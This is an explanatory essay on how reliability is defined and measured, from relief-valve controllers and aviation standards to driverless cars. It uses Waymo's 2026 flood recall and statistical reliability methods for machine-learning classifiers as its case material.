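# How reliability is defined and measured for autonomous systems with rare, multi-hazard failures

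## How reliability is defined and measured for deterministic automation

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail and how to make them fail less often. It developed around machines with one known job, such as a controller that opens a relief valve when the pressure in a chemical vessel passes a limit. The controller's designers can specify the range of inputs it will receive, the correct response to each, and the temperatures and supply voltages at which its electronics must work. Nobody can list every street scene a driverless car will meet, and for some scenes two careful drivers would disagree about the correct response.

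The controller is deterministic automation, meaning it has a complete written specification and gives the same response whenever its input and internal state are the same. The car is an autonomous system, meaning it chooses its own actions in surroundings its designers could not fully list, usually with components that learned their behaviour from data. Regulators and buyers want a reliability figure for both, but the methods for producing one come almost entirely from deterministic automation and the hardware that preceded it. Many of these methods date from the 1940s and 1950s. Vacuum tubes in wartime radar sets failed often and at great cost, and in the 1940s the US military gave the word "reliability" its modern technical sense. In 1950 the Department of Defense set up an advisory group on electronic equipment, which recommended improving components, setting reliability requirements for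 suppliers, and collecting failure data from the field.

### The definition and its three parts

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of demands. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University, which follow Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, define software reliability in nearly the same way, as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified time, in a given environment, for a given purpose.

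A reliability figure is meaningful only for a specified function, set of conditions, and exposure, which is a length of time or a number of demands. For the relief controller, a few lines are enough to specify all three. The function might be to open the valve fully within two seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar and to keep it closed at all other times. The conditions might be an air temperature between −20 and 60 °C, a 24-volt supply, and a clean, non-corrosive fluid. The exposure might be ten years of service or the next time the pressure passes 10 bar.

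Engineers measure reliability per demand or per unit of time, depending on how the system operates. A relief valve stays closed for years but must open when the pressure rises, so engineers count its failures per demand. A flight-control computer runs continuously from take-off to landing, so they count its failures per hour.

### Faults, failures and hazards

A fault is a defect in a part, program or design that can cause a failure, such as a corroded contact in the relief system's pressure sensor. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it is required to do, such as the valve staying shut at 11 bar. A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a vessel above its pressure limit with people nearby. This hazard exists even if the vessel never bursts.

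*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a step between fault and failure, called an error. An error is an incorrect state inside the system, such as a controller's memory holding a reading of 7 bar while the vessel is at 11 bar. An error does not always lead to a failure, because the next correct reading may overwrite it or the program may never use it. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and it can stay dormant for the whole life of the machine.

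The word "error" has another meaning in aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe enough. It defines an error as a mistake by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Such errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. This distinction affects probability calculations because the FAA assigns probabilities to failures and handles development errors by other means.

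It is usually easy to tell whether the relief controller has failed, because its specification gives a pressure and a time limit. But Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its function badly, so a system can fail with every part intact. They add that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only from their consequences.

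Reliability differs from safety, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A relief valve that opens at 10 bar every time for twenty years is reliable, but it is unsafe if its outlet sends hot solvent vapour across a walkway. A railway signal that turns red whenever it detects an internal fault is unreliable if it detects one every week, but it is still safe, because each fault stops trains rather than causing a collision.

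The signal is fail-safe as Avižienis and colleagues define the term, meaning that its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. This works only where there is a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping a train, and an aircraft at cruising height has none. Aviation therefore uses "fail-safe" differently. The FAA's version requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is, and to design the system so that the failure is not catastrophic.

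Availability is the probability that a system is ready for use at a given moment. Two systems with the same availability can differ in reliability. A service that is down for 0.1 per cent of the time has an availability of 99.9 per cent, whether it has one outage of 8.8 hours in a year or an outage of 3.6 seconds in every hour. The second pattern would make the service useless to anyone who needs an uninterrupted hour. Robustness and resilience have looser meanings, which vary between fields. Robustness usually means acceptable performance outside the stated conditions, such as when the controller still works at 70 °C. Resilience usually means recovery after a disturbance, such as when the controller restarts correctly after a power cut.

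### The standard measures

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour. If λ stays constant, the probability of surviving for a time t without failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The formula comes from dividing the time t into n short slices. The chance of failure in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no failure in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as n grows. With λ = 0.0001 per hour, the controller has a 90.5 per cent chance of running 1,000 hours without failure.

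When the failure rate is constant, the mean time between failures is 1/λ, here 10,000 hours. The chance of running that long without a failure is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, so the figure misleads the many people who read it as an expected lifetime. A hundred machines running for 100 hours each, with one failure among them, also give an estimate of 10,000 hours, even though no machine has run that long.

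The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter from a study of how the US Department of Defense tests its equipment, describes the customary procedure, in which testers divide the total running time of all the units tested by the number of failures. If five controllers run for 2,000 hours each and have four failures in total, the estimated mean time between failures is 2,500 hours, and the estimated chance of completing a 100-hour mission is exp(−0.04), about 96 per cent.

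This division is valid if every repair returns the machine to a state "as good as new", every test article has the same distribution of times to failure, and that distribution is exponential, meaning that the failure rate is constant. The National Research Council defends these assumptions as convenient and often reasonable, but acknowledges that replacing one part in a machine with thousands leaves the machine about as worn as it was before ("as bad as old"), and that ageing equipment fails more often as its operating hours increase.

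Assuming a constant failure rate can change a reliability estimate considerably. A common alternative is the Weibull distribution, R(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵝ), where η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. Setting β = 1 gives a constant failure rate, while β above 1 gives a rate that rises with time, as it does with wear. The mean time to failure alone is therefore not enough to choose a device for a short mission. Suppose two devices both have a mean of 10,000 hours, but one has a constant failure rate and the other has β = 2. The constant-rate device has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours, and the wearing device has a 99.2 per cent chance. For 20,000 hours, the chances are 13.5 per cent for the constant-rate device and 4.3 per cent for the wearing device.

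For systems that act on demand, the basic measure is the probability of failure on demand. Testers can estimate it by dividing failures by trials. The National Research Council distinguishes a best estimate from a "demonstrated" reliability, which is a lower confidence limit. If 49 of 50 missile launches succeed, the best estimate of reliability is 98 per cent, but the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is about 91 per cent.

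A relief valve rarely has to open, so engineers usually calculate its probability of failure on demand from a failure rate and a test schedule. A valve that has seized shut goes unnoticed until someone tests it or the pressure rises. If such failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the valve every τ hours, a failure happens on average halfway through the interval and leaves the valve unable to open for the remaining half. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about λτ/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours), this is 0.0044, and testing twice as often halves it. The same valve is therefore less reliable in a plant that skips tests.

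The rate of occurrence of failures is the number of failures per hour or per thousand transactions. CCSU recommends it for systems that handle many similar requests in quick succession and reserves probability of failure on demand for services that people rarely request.

### Parts in series and in parallel

A system is in series when it needs all its parts to work. Its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts, R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. If the parts have constant failure rates, the system's failure rate is the sum of theirs. A series system of a thousand such components, each with a mean time between failures of a million hours, has a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours. Because failure rates add in this way, early work on electronics focused heavily on better components.

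The relief function needs a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Suppose their probabilities of failure on demand are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0044. When failure probabilities are this small, the product rule amounts to adding them, so the chain's probability of failure on demand is about 0.0055, and the valve accounts for four-fifths of it.

Redundancy means having more than one independent way to perform a function. If either of two valves can relieve the pressure alone, the function fails only when both fail. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is the product of their individual failure probabilities. For two valves at 0.0044 each, that is about 0.00002, which lowers the failure probability of the whole chain to about 0.0011. Almost all of the remaining probability comes from the sensor, so a third valve would add cost but almost no reliability.

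Redundancy that protects against one kind of failure can make the opposite kind more likely. A relief valve can fail by staying shut when it should open or by opening when it should stay shut. Suppose each valve opens without cause once in twenty years. If the plant has two valves and either can vent the vessel, a needless release happens about once in ten years. If both valves must open to vent the vessel, needless releases become very rare, but the chance of failing to relieve the pressure doubles to about 0.0088. The usual compromise is voting, in which three identical units receive the same input and the system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two units fail. If each unit fails with probability p, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.0003 when p is 0.01.

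All of these products assume that the units fail independently. CCSU notes that three-way voting in hardware assumes that most failures come from broken parts rather than design faults, and that parts seldom break at the same time. If an input triggers a fault in a program, three copies of that program will all return the same wrong answer, and voting will not catch the error.

### How engineers set targets

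The most widely used general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and electronic protection systems, and standards for railways, cars and process plants are derived from it. Each safety function has a target called a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The range of failure rates or probabilities for each level depends on whether the function acts more than once a year.

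| Safety integrity level | Demands once a year or less: average probability of failure on demand | More frequent or continuous use: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that fails on one demand in ten and receives one demand a year fails dangerously about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so the bands roughly match at one demand a year, the boundary between the columns. The table counts only dangerous failures, so it excludes a needless release from the relief valve, even though that costs money.

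A risk assessment determines the level required for a given function. Suppose the pressure in the vessel would exceed its limit once in five years, and the owner will tolerate an unrelieved overpressure no more than once in 1,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 of demands, which is in the band for level 2. The single-valve chain described above fails on 0.0055 of demands, slightly more than the target allows. Testing the valve every six months would reduce this to 0.0033, which meets the target without new hardware. Adding a second valve would also meet the target.

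The probability target is only one of the standard's requirements. The standard also sets minimum levels of redundancy and rates each device for the quality of its design process. The lowest of these ratings caps the level that engineers can claim for the whole function, however good the calculated probability. So although the standard is best known for its probability bands, it uses them only for failures from broken parts and addresses design faults by judging the design process.

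In civil aviation, the FAA defines a failure condition as an effect on the aircraft or the people in it that one or more failures or errors can cause. The agency allows a lower probability for more severe effects.

| Failure condition | Effect | Allowable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
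| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last row is the source of the well-known target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which was derived from rough estimates. When the British Civil Aviation Authority was certifying Concorde in the 1960s, it took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. The authority found it impractical to check the total across every potentially catastrophic failure condition, so it assumed that an aircraft has no more than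 a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The target applies to each condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 60,000 hours in its lifetime, accumulates 60 million hours, over which a condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times. This matches the verbal version of the rule, that a catastrophic condition should never occur in the life of the aircraft type. With a hundred conditions at the limit, six occurrences would be expected. The FAA says the numerical limits are not accident-rate goals, and defends keeping them on the ground that safety in service has been acceptable when they are used alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement.

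A manufacturer also cannot satisfy the regulator with a calculation alone. A single failure must not be catastrophic, whatever its rate, and a computed 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The calculation nearly always involves a combination of failures. In the circular's example, a catastrophe requires a hidden failure, present with probability 1/1,000, and a second failure that occurs at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Nobody has observed that combination over a billion hours, so the result depends on two figures that engineers can measure and on the assumption that the failures are independent.

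### Why software gets a process and not a failure rate

Engineers estimate a relay's failure rate from records of many similar relays. Software has no equivalent failure rate, because program text does not wear out or break. When software fails, the cause is a design fault that every copy has contained since release. *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, gives the industry's position that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. It says aerospace therefore relies on finding and removing them during development.

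The standard DO-178C sets out those activities for airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, publishes it, and the FAA accepts it as a means of showing compliance. The FAA reasons that engineers can characterise a simple device completely by testing everything it can do, but cannot do this for a complex one, either because nobody can determine all the states of the system and adjacent systems or because there would be too many tests. For example, three 16-bit sensor readings have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Testing each combination once, at a million tests a second, would take nearly nine years, even without accounting for data the program stores from earlier readings.

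The manufacturer uses what the regulator calls development assurance instead of exhaustive testing. This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the team has found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C divides the work into five levels based on the consequences of a software failure, and the safety assessment of the whole system determines which level applies. According to Rapita Systems, the level sets how rigorous development and testing must be. The software team tests against the requirements and uses analysis where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive.

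One example of rigorous testing is modified condition/decision coverage, a criterion that IEC 61508 can require for its higher safety integrity levels. It calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the relief program might open the valve if the pressure is high and the sensor is valid, or if an operator presses a button. This decision has three conditions and eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests are enough to meet the criterion. A decision with twenty conditions has about a million combinations and needs as few as twenty-one tests. However, the criterion cannot expose a condition that the programmer forgot to write.

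The failure rates often listed beside each level in summaries of DO-178C apply to aircraft-level failure conditions, not to the software itself. A rate of less than one in a billion hours beside the top level therefore does not mean that the software fails that rarely. The FAA applies its probabilities only to "statistically controllable" contributors, and no formula converts an assurance level into failures per hour. Measuring the software's failure rate directly is not a practical alternative, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of operation.

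The case that the process delivers the reliability that the severity demands rests largely on the service record of aircraft developed this way. That record is decent evidence for other software written from requirements by similar methods. It is much weaker evidence for software trained on data, where there may be no line-by-line path from a requirement to the code.

### Why a fixed program still gets a probability

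We can speak of probability even for a program that always gives the same response to the same input and state, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive.

Avižienis and colleagues describe the mechanism: a dormant fault becomes active when the system receives a particular input, which they call the activation pattern. Let x stand for an input together with the internal state of the program. Let f(x) equal 1 if the program fails on x, and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the probability that x turns up on a given demand. Then

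probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) f(x),

with the sum running over every possible x. There is nothing random in f. All of the chance sits in p, which engineers call the operational profile: how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use.

The same program can therefore have different reliabilities in different plants. Suppose the relief program contains a fault that appears only when the pressure rises faster than 40 bar per second. In a plant where the vessel warms slowly, one demand in 50,000 might exceed that rate, so the probability of failure on demand from this fault would be 0.00002. In a plant that handles reactions that can run away, one demand in 200 might exceed it, and the probability would be 0.005, which would use up the whole allowance worked out earlier for a level 2 function.

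The formula also shows why counting bugs is a poor guide to reliability. According to CCSU, removing a percentage of the faults need not improve reliability by the same percentage, because many faults are in code that seldom runs. If one of a program's ten faults causes 90 per cent of the failures, fixing the other nine reduces failures by only a tenth. Users also learn to avoid the features that fail, which changes p and makes the program seem to have improved.

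Software can degrade as its internal state changes, much as a machine wears out. Avižienis and colleagues call this software aging, and their examples are memory leaks, locked files that the program never releases, and accumulated rounding errors. A controller with a slow memory leak may work correctly for months after a restart and then stop. Its input and state still fully determine its response, but to an engineer who sees only the failure log, it looks like a machine with a rising failure rate.

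### What the measures take for granted

These methods have worked well for relief valves and airliners, partly because both come close to meeting the methods' assumptions. Those assumptions are easy to miss in the formulas, where they appear as a constant or a multiplication sign.

Calculating a failure rate requires a complete specification, because someone must be able to decide whether each event counts as a failure. With a limit of 10 bar and two seconds, two inspectors reading the same log will reach the same count. Where the specification leaves out a case, the count depends on who is judging. CCSU makes the related point that users do not read specifications, so the reliability they perceive can differ from what engineers report.

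The operating conditions must also be known and must stay as they were in the test. According to the National Research Council, there is "no such thing as a single true mean time between failures" for any system. Reliability varies with stresses, use and maintenance, so an estimate from one test applies only to the circumstances of that test unless someone uses statistical methods to extend it. Aviation fixes the conditions in advance. Manufacturers must allow for turbulence, lightning and radio interference, but only up to a severity set by certification standards and precedent, and the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for many weather and flight conditions. Manufacturers therefore have an existing operational profile, which remains useful because the frequency of these conditions changes slowly.

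This approach also requires a list of hazards that engineers can finish and work through item by item. The 10⁻⁹ target comes from dividing an allowance among a hundred failure conditions, which makes sense only if the conditions can be counted and the list is more or less complete. In practice, a team goes through each function of the aircraft and asks what happens if it is lost or goes wrong. The FAA warns that several minor or major conditions may together be hazardous or catastrophic, and it asks for analysis of the combinations that engineers can anticipate, but the analysis still starts from individual conditions.

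Where such a list is infeasible, the regulator does not require the calculation. The FAA exempts certain emergency-exit and lighting equipment from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probability of each scenario. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers it infeasible, at present, to quantify flight-crew errors. Long before driverless cars, regulators in the most quantitative safety regime were already dealing with situations too varied to list and human behaviour they could not express as a rate.

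The redundancy formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA requires the manufacturer to show this independence. Under its definition, a set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. Two computers that share a power supply therefore count as one item for this purpose. Manufacturers have to look for fires, leaking fluids, burst tyres, shared sensors and common design mistakes that could disable both halves of a redundant pair.

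Finally, the design has to stay the same while the hours accumulate. Dividing hours by failures treats all the hours as evidence about one machine, so a change to the machine puts the earlier hours in doubt. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis and the development-assurance data behind it. The assessment may lead to a one-line statement that the old analysis still applies or to a new plan for showing compliance. This is workable for equipment that changes every few years. A relief controller can run the same program for two decades, so its failure record applies to the machine now on the vessel, but a driving program that its developer revises every month has only about a month of record for each version.

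## What counts as a failure when no part has broken

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but kept driving. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, 2026, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*). On 4 April, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city.

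Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that 100 percent of the vehicles have the defect (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In a recall for a badly made part, the figure can be much lower because only some of the parts are defective. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

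Recall forms fit software awkwardly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which concerns Waymo cars and school buses, lists the part number as "N/A" and identifies the defective item by date, as every software release from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November 2025 release. In September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm.

Nothing had worn out or snapped in San Antonio, and the software had even detected the water, but most people would still call the incident a failure. To say what failed, we have to use the definition of reliability and ask what the car's function was, under what conditions, and over what exposure.

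### What the car was supposed to do

The relief controller's function can be stated in one sentence because it depends on only two thresholds, 10 bar and two seconds. A similar rule for water on the road would have to account for the depth, the current, the state of the road underneath and the distance to the next car behind. The simpler rule "Stop whenever there is water" produces the opposite error, stopping when the car could get through. In early May a Waymo blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. In November, robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service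 in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The right behaviour is between these errors, and nobody has specified it for every road and depth.

Two international standards for road vehicles treat this gap differently, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. Examples are a broken brake sensor and a bug that loses a braking command. The standard's implicit assumption is that a car that carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe.

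A system can do what its makers intended and still be defective. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The San Antonio incident may have been similar. Under ISO 26262, the car malfunctioned if Waymo's engineers meant it to stop at doubtful water, but not if they meant it to slow down and proceed. The recall filing does not give their intent.

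ISO 26262 also grades each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and its controllability, which is roughly how easily people could avoid the harm once the hazard appears. Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic when a car has no driver to swerve or brake.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. It keeps the older standard's definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk", and adds a new source of danger, the functional insufficiency. This can be a gap in the specification, such as having no rule to stop for deep water on a 40 mph road, or a limit of the technology. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said that Waymos, like people, can struggle to tell how deep a puddle is. A functional insufficiency has no effect until a particular circumstance,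 called a triggering condition, exposes it. Faults in ordinary software also lie dormant until something activates them, but a functional insufficiency may be something nobody thought to write.

Under ISO 21448, the San Antonio event can be classified as a safety problem whatever the engineers intended, but someone still has to find the triggering conditions. Developers using the standard search for unknown hazardous scenarios and address them until the remaining risk is reasonable. This works only if they can reach that point before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that they can for public roads, where a very large number of individually rare hazards may together account for much of the risk.

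### Where the car was supposed to work

For a driverless car, the stated conditions are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times its designers built it for. Regulators also approve this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the California Public Utilities Commission refers to an expanded domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025.

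The domain specifies which situations are included, but not how often each one occurs. The operational profile gives those frequencies. Houston and Phoenix could share a domain that permits driving in rain, but a failure rate measured in Phoenix would underestimate the rate in Houston, where roads flood far more often.

The recall shows how the two interact. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed what its filing calls the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. In the formula for probability of failure on demand, Σ p(x) f(x), this lowers p(x) for flooded roads but does not change f(x), so a car that met such water anyway could still drive in. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing a remedy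 and required an amended report describing it. Waymo changed f(x) later. When service returned to San Antonio in September, the company had updated the software's ability to detect floodwater and adjust its route, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxi after April flooding incident* (2026).

Restricting the domain also changes what a reliability figure means. In late May, Waymo paused service in six southern cities because of flooding (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Such pauses reduce failures per mile by keeping cars off the road when floods are likely, but they also reduce availability. An operator that stopped service whenever it rained could report a very low failure rate even if people could not depend on the service.

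Learned software has a second kind of boundary, which is harder to draw. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) include in the environment whatever the training data defines. They say that a system may not recognise an object missing from that data, and place such an object beyond the intended operating environment. This is a reasonable explanation of why systems fail, but it is far too lenient as a rule for counting failures. A developer could call any unfamiliar object out of scope after the crash, and nobody could have checked the boundary beforehand, whereas a controller's temperature range is on its data sheet before it leaves the factory.

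### Hours, miles, trips and decisions

Hong and colleagues divide the definition of reliability into failure, time and environment, and note that calendar time is often the wrong measure. They suggest counting use cycles for AI systems in general, calls for a single algorithm, and miles for driverless cars.

The choice greatly affects how a result looks. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Suppose a fleet of this size makes exactly 500,000 trips in a week, an average trip covers 5 miles in 20 minutes, the software makes ten driving decisions a second, and one car drives into a flood.

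| Unit of exposure | Amount in the week | Failures per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mile | 2.5 million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hour | 167,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Decision | 6 billion | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four rows describe the same car in wet conditions. Its figure per hour is 6,000 times aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The last row's figure looks better than that target only because it isn't per hour.

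Each unit can also be misleading. Crash statistics for human drivers usually use miles, which makes it easy to compare a fleet with them, but a mile of empty freeway contains far fewer chances to go wrong than a mile of city street. Counting hours gives more weight to slow traffic. Counting decisions overstates the evidence, even when there are billions of them, because two decisions made a tenth of a second apart concern nearly the same scene and provide little more evidence than one.

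For a specific hazard, the most informative unit is the demand, as it was for the relief valve. If a fleet meets 50 impassable flooded roads and drives into two of them, it fails on 4 per cent of demands, however many dry miles it drove in between. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had data from 170 million fully autonomous miles. Those miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, but they are evidence about floods only to the extent that the cars met floods. The recall covers driving systems produced as far back as March 2022, so the defect may have been dormant for years while the mileage grew. Demands are hard to count because they must first be detected. A pressure sensor records every time the pressure passes 10 bar, but a car that fails to recognise deep water will not log the encounter.

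### Is the difference non-determinism?

One explanation for these difficulties is that autonomous systems such as driving software, unlike the relief controller, can seem non-deterministic even when they are not. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) write in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that machine learning increases this "apparent non-determinism" and therefore calls for probabilistic claims.

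A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps using numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Once the developer freezes the weights, the same image normally produces the same label, but some sources of variation remain. A language model may generate its next word partly at random, which is one reason AI agents can behave differently from one run to the next. Parallel processors may also add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change how the result is rounded. Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random seed and the order of operations, though this usually slows the system down.

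Repeatability and reliability are separate properties. If Waymo had removed all non-determinism from its software, the same sensor data and internal state would make the software drive the car into the flood on every replay. That would help an investigator considerably, but it would not prevent the failure. Conversely, a program that chooses at random between two safe routes is non-deterministic and might never fail.

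Two other differences matter more. The first is that a frozen network gives repeatable responses but has no complete specification to check them against, so testers often cannot tell whether an output is right without asking a person. Systems without learned parts have this problem too. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report that approaches with explicit rules are often easier to verify than machine learning. But they list modelling an unpredictable physical environment as a separate challenge, and explicit rules do not make that environment more predictable.

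The other difference is how much we can infer about similar inputs from one successful test. If the relief program passes at 10.5 and 11 bar, an engineer can read the line that compares the pressure with 10 and see that 10.7 gets no special treatment. Ordinary programs can also fail at one odd value, but a branch in the code causes the failure, and someone can look for it. A learned classifier has no such branch, and a change too small for a person to notice in an image can change the label the classifier gives it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

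Dong and colleagues cite evidence that such an image is not simply a borderline case. In the image datasets that an earlier study examined, pictures with different true labels were always at least a certain distance apart, measured by how much their pixels differ. Half that distance was typically three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness researchers try. If the classifier's label changes after such a small alteration, the picture's content is the same and the classifier is wrong. Stability alone is not enough because, as Dong and colleagues observe, a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but useless.

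### Reliability as a weighted sum over cells

Dong and colleagues turn these observations into a definition for learned classifiers. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input, written λ, which extends the probability of failure on demand. In principle it is the formula already used for the relief program, with every possible image in place of every possible pressure reading. Since nobody can examine every image, they divide the input space into small regions, called cells, and calculate

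λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels the road ahead as passable or impassable, and three cells cover all of its inputs. Real cells are far smaller, and the numbers here are invented.

| Road ahead | Chance of occurring | Chance of error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
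| Dry (passable) | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 |
| Shallow water (passable) | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.0000099 |
| Deep water (impassable) | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.00004 |

The products add up to about 0.00006, or six errors in 100,000 images. Two-thirds of these errors come from the deep-water cell, which makes up one image in 10,000. In a stormy month with ten times as many deep-water images, the total rises to about 0.00042, although the classifier has not changed. If weather restrictions instead cut deep-water images to a tenth of their original share, the total falls to about 0.000024. The sum also combines mistakes that cause needless stops, in the first two rows, with mistakes that send the car into the water, in the third. Dong and colleagues say that their method can treat such types of error separately, as when a classifier mistakes a red light for green.

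To estimate λ, they make each cell small enough that every input in it should have the same true label. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell from recorded data, smoothing between the recorded points, and estimate each cell's error rate by testing random inputs from it. They then combine the uncertainties into an upper bound on λ. In one demonstration, the inputs were pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 62,500 cells. The estimate was 0.49 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent for a plain average over the cells, so accounting for the profile raised the estimate by more than half.

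However, the same classifier got 1.8 per cent of its test data wrong, more than three times the method's upper bound of about 0.49 per cent. The way the method handles cells that contain no data probably contributes to this gap. Nobody knows the true label in those cells, so the method treats the classifier's most common answer there as correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method counts no errors. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, but not for the possibility that an assumption like this one is false.

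Other assumptions are just as demanding. The recorded data must reflect actual use, but developers often balance their training data so that rare classes appear about as often as common ones. A profile estimated from such data would greatly overstate how often floods occur. Successive inputs must also be independent, which frames from a moving car are not. The number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the input. For a 28-by-28 image, dividing each pixel's range into 250 levels would give a number of cells 1,880 digits long. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few features and examine only a sample of cells, which makes the calculation possible but no longer covers the whole space.

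The method also measures one component rather than the whole car. In San Antonio, the software detected water that might be impassable. That could count as a success in the detector's score, because whatever went wrong came after detection. Dong and colleagues connect components to the whole system with fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine into a system failure. A fault tree would capture this case only if someone had included a branch for a car that detects deep water and drives on.

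### Whether to redefine safety

Koopman and Widen argue that the problem is partly the definitions. The standards left out several jobs that human drivers have always done: coping with things nobody anticipated, deciding when conditions are too bad to continue, making room for everyone else, and obeying the law. Without a driver, the machine has to do them. One of their examples is a robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely and then blocks an ambulance or fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis. No investigation definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, and they would hardly count under most definitions of safety.

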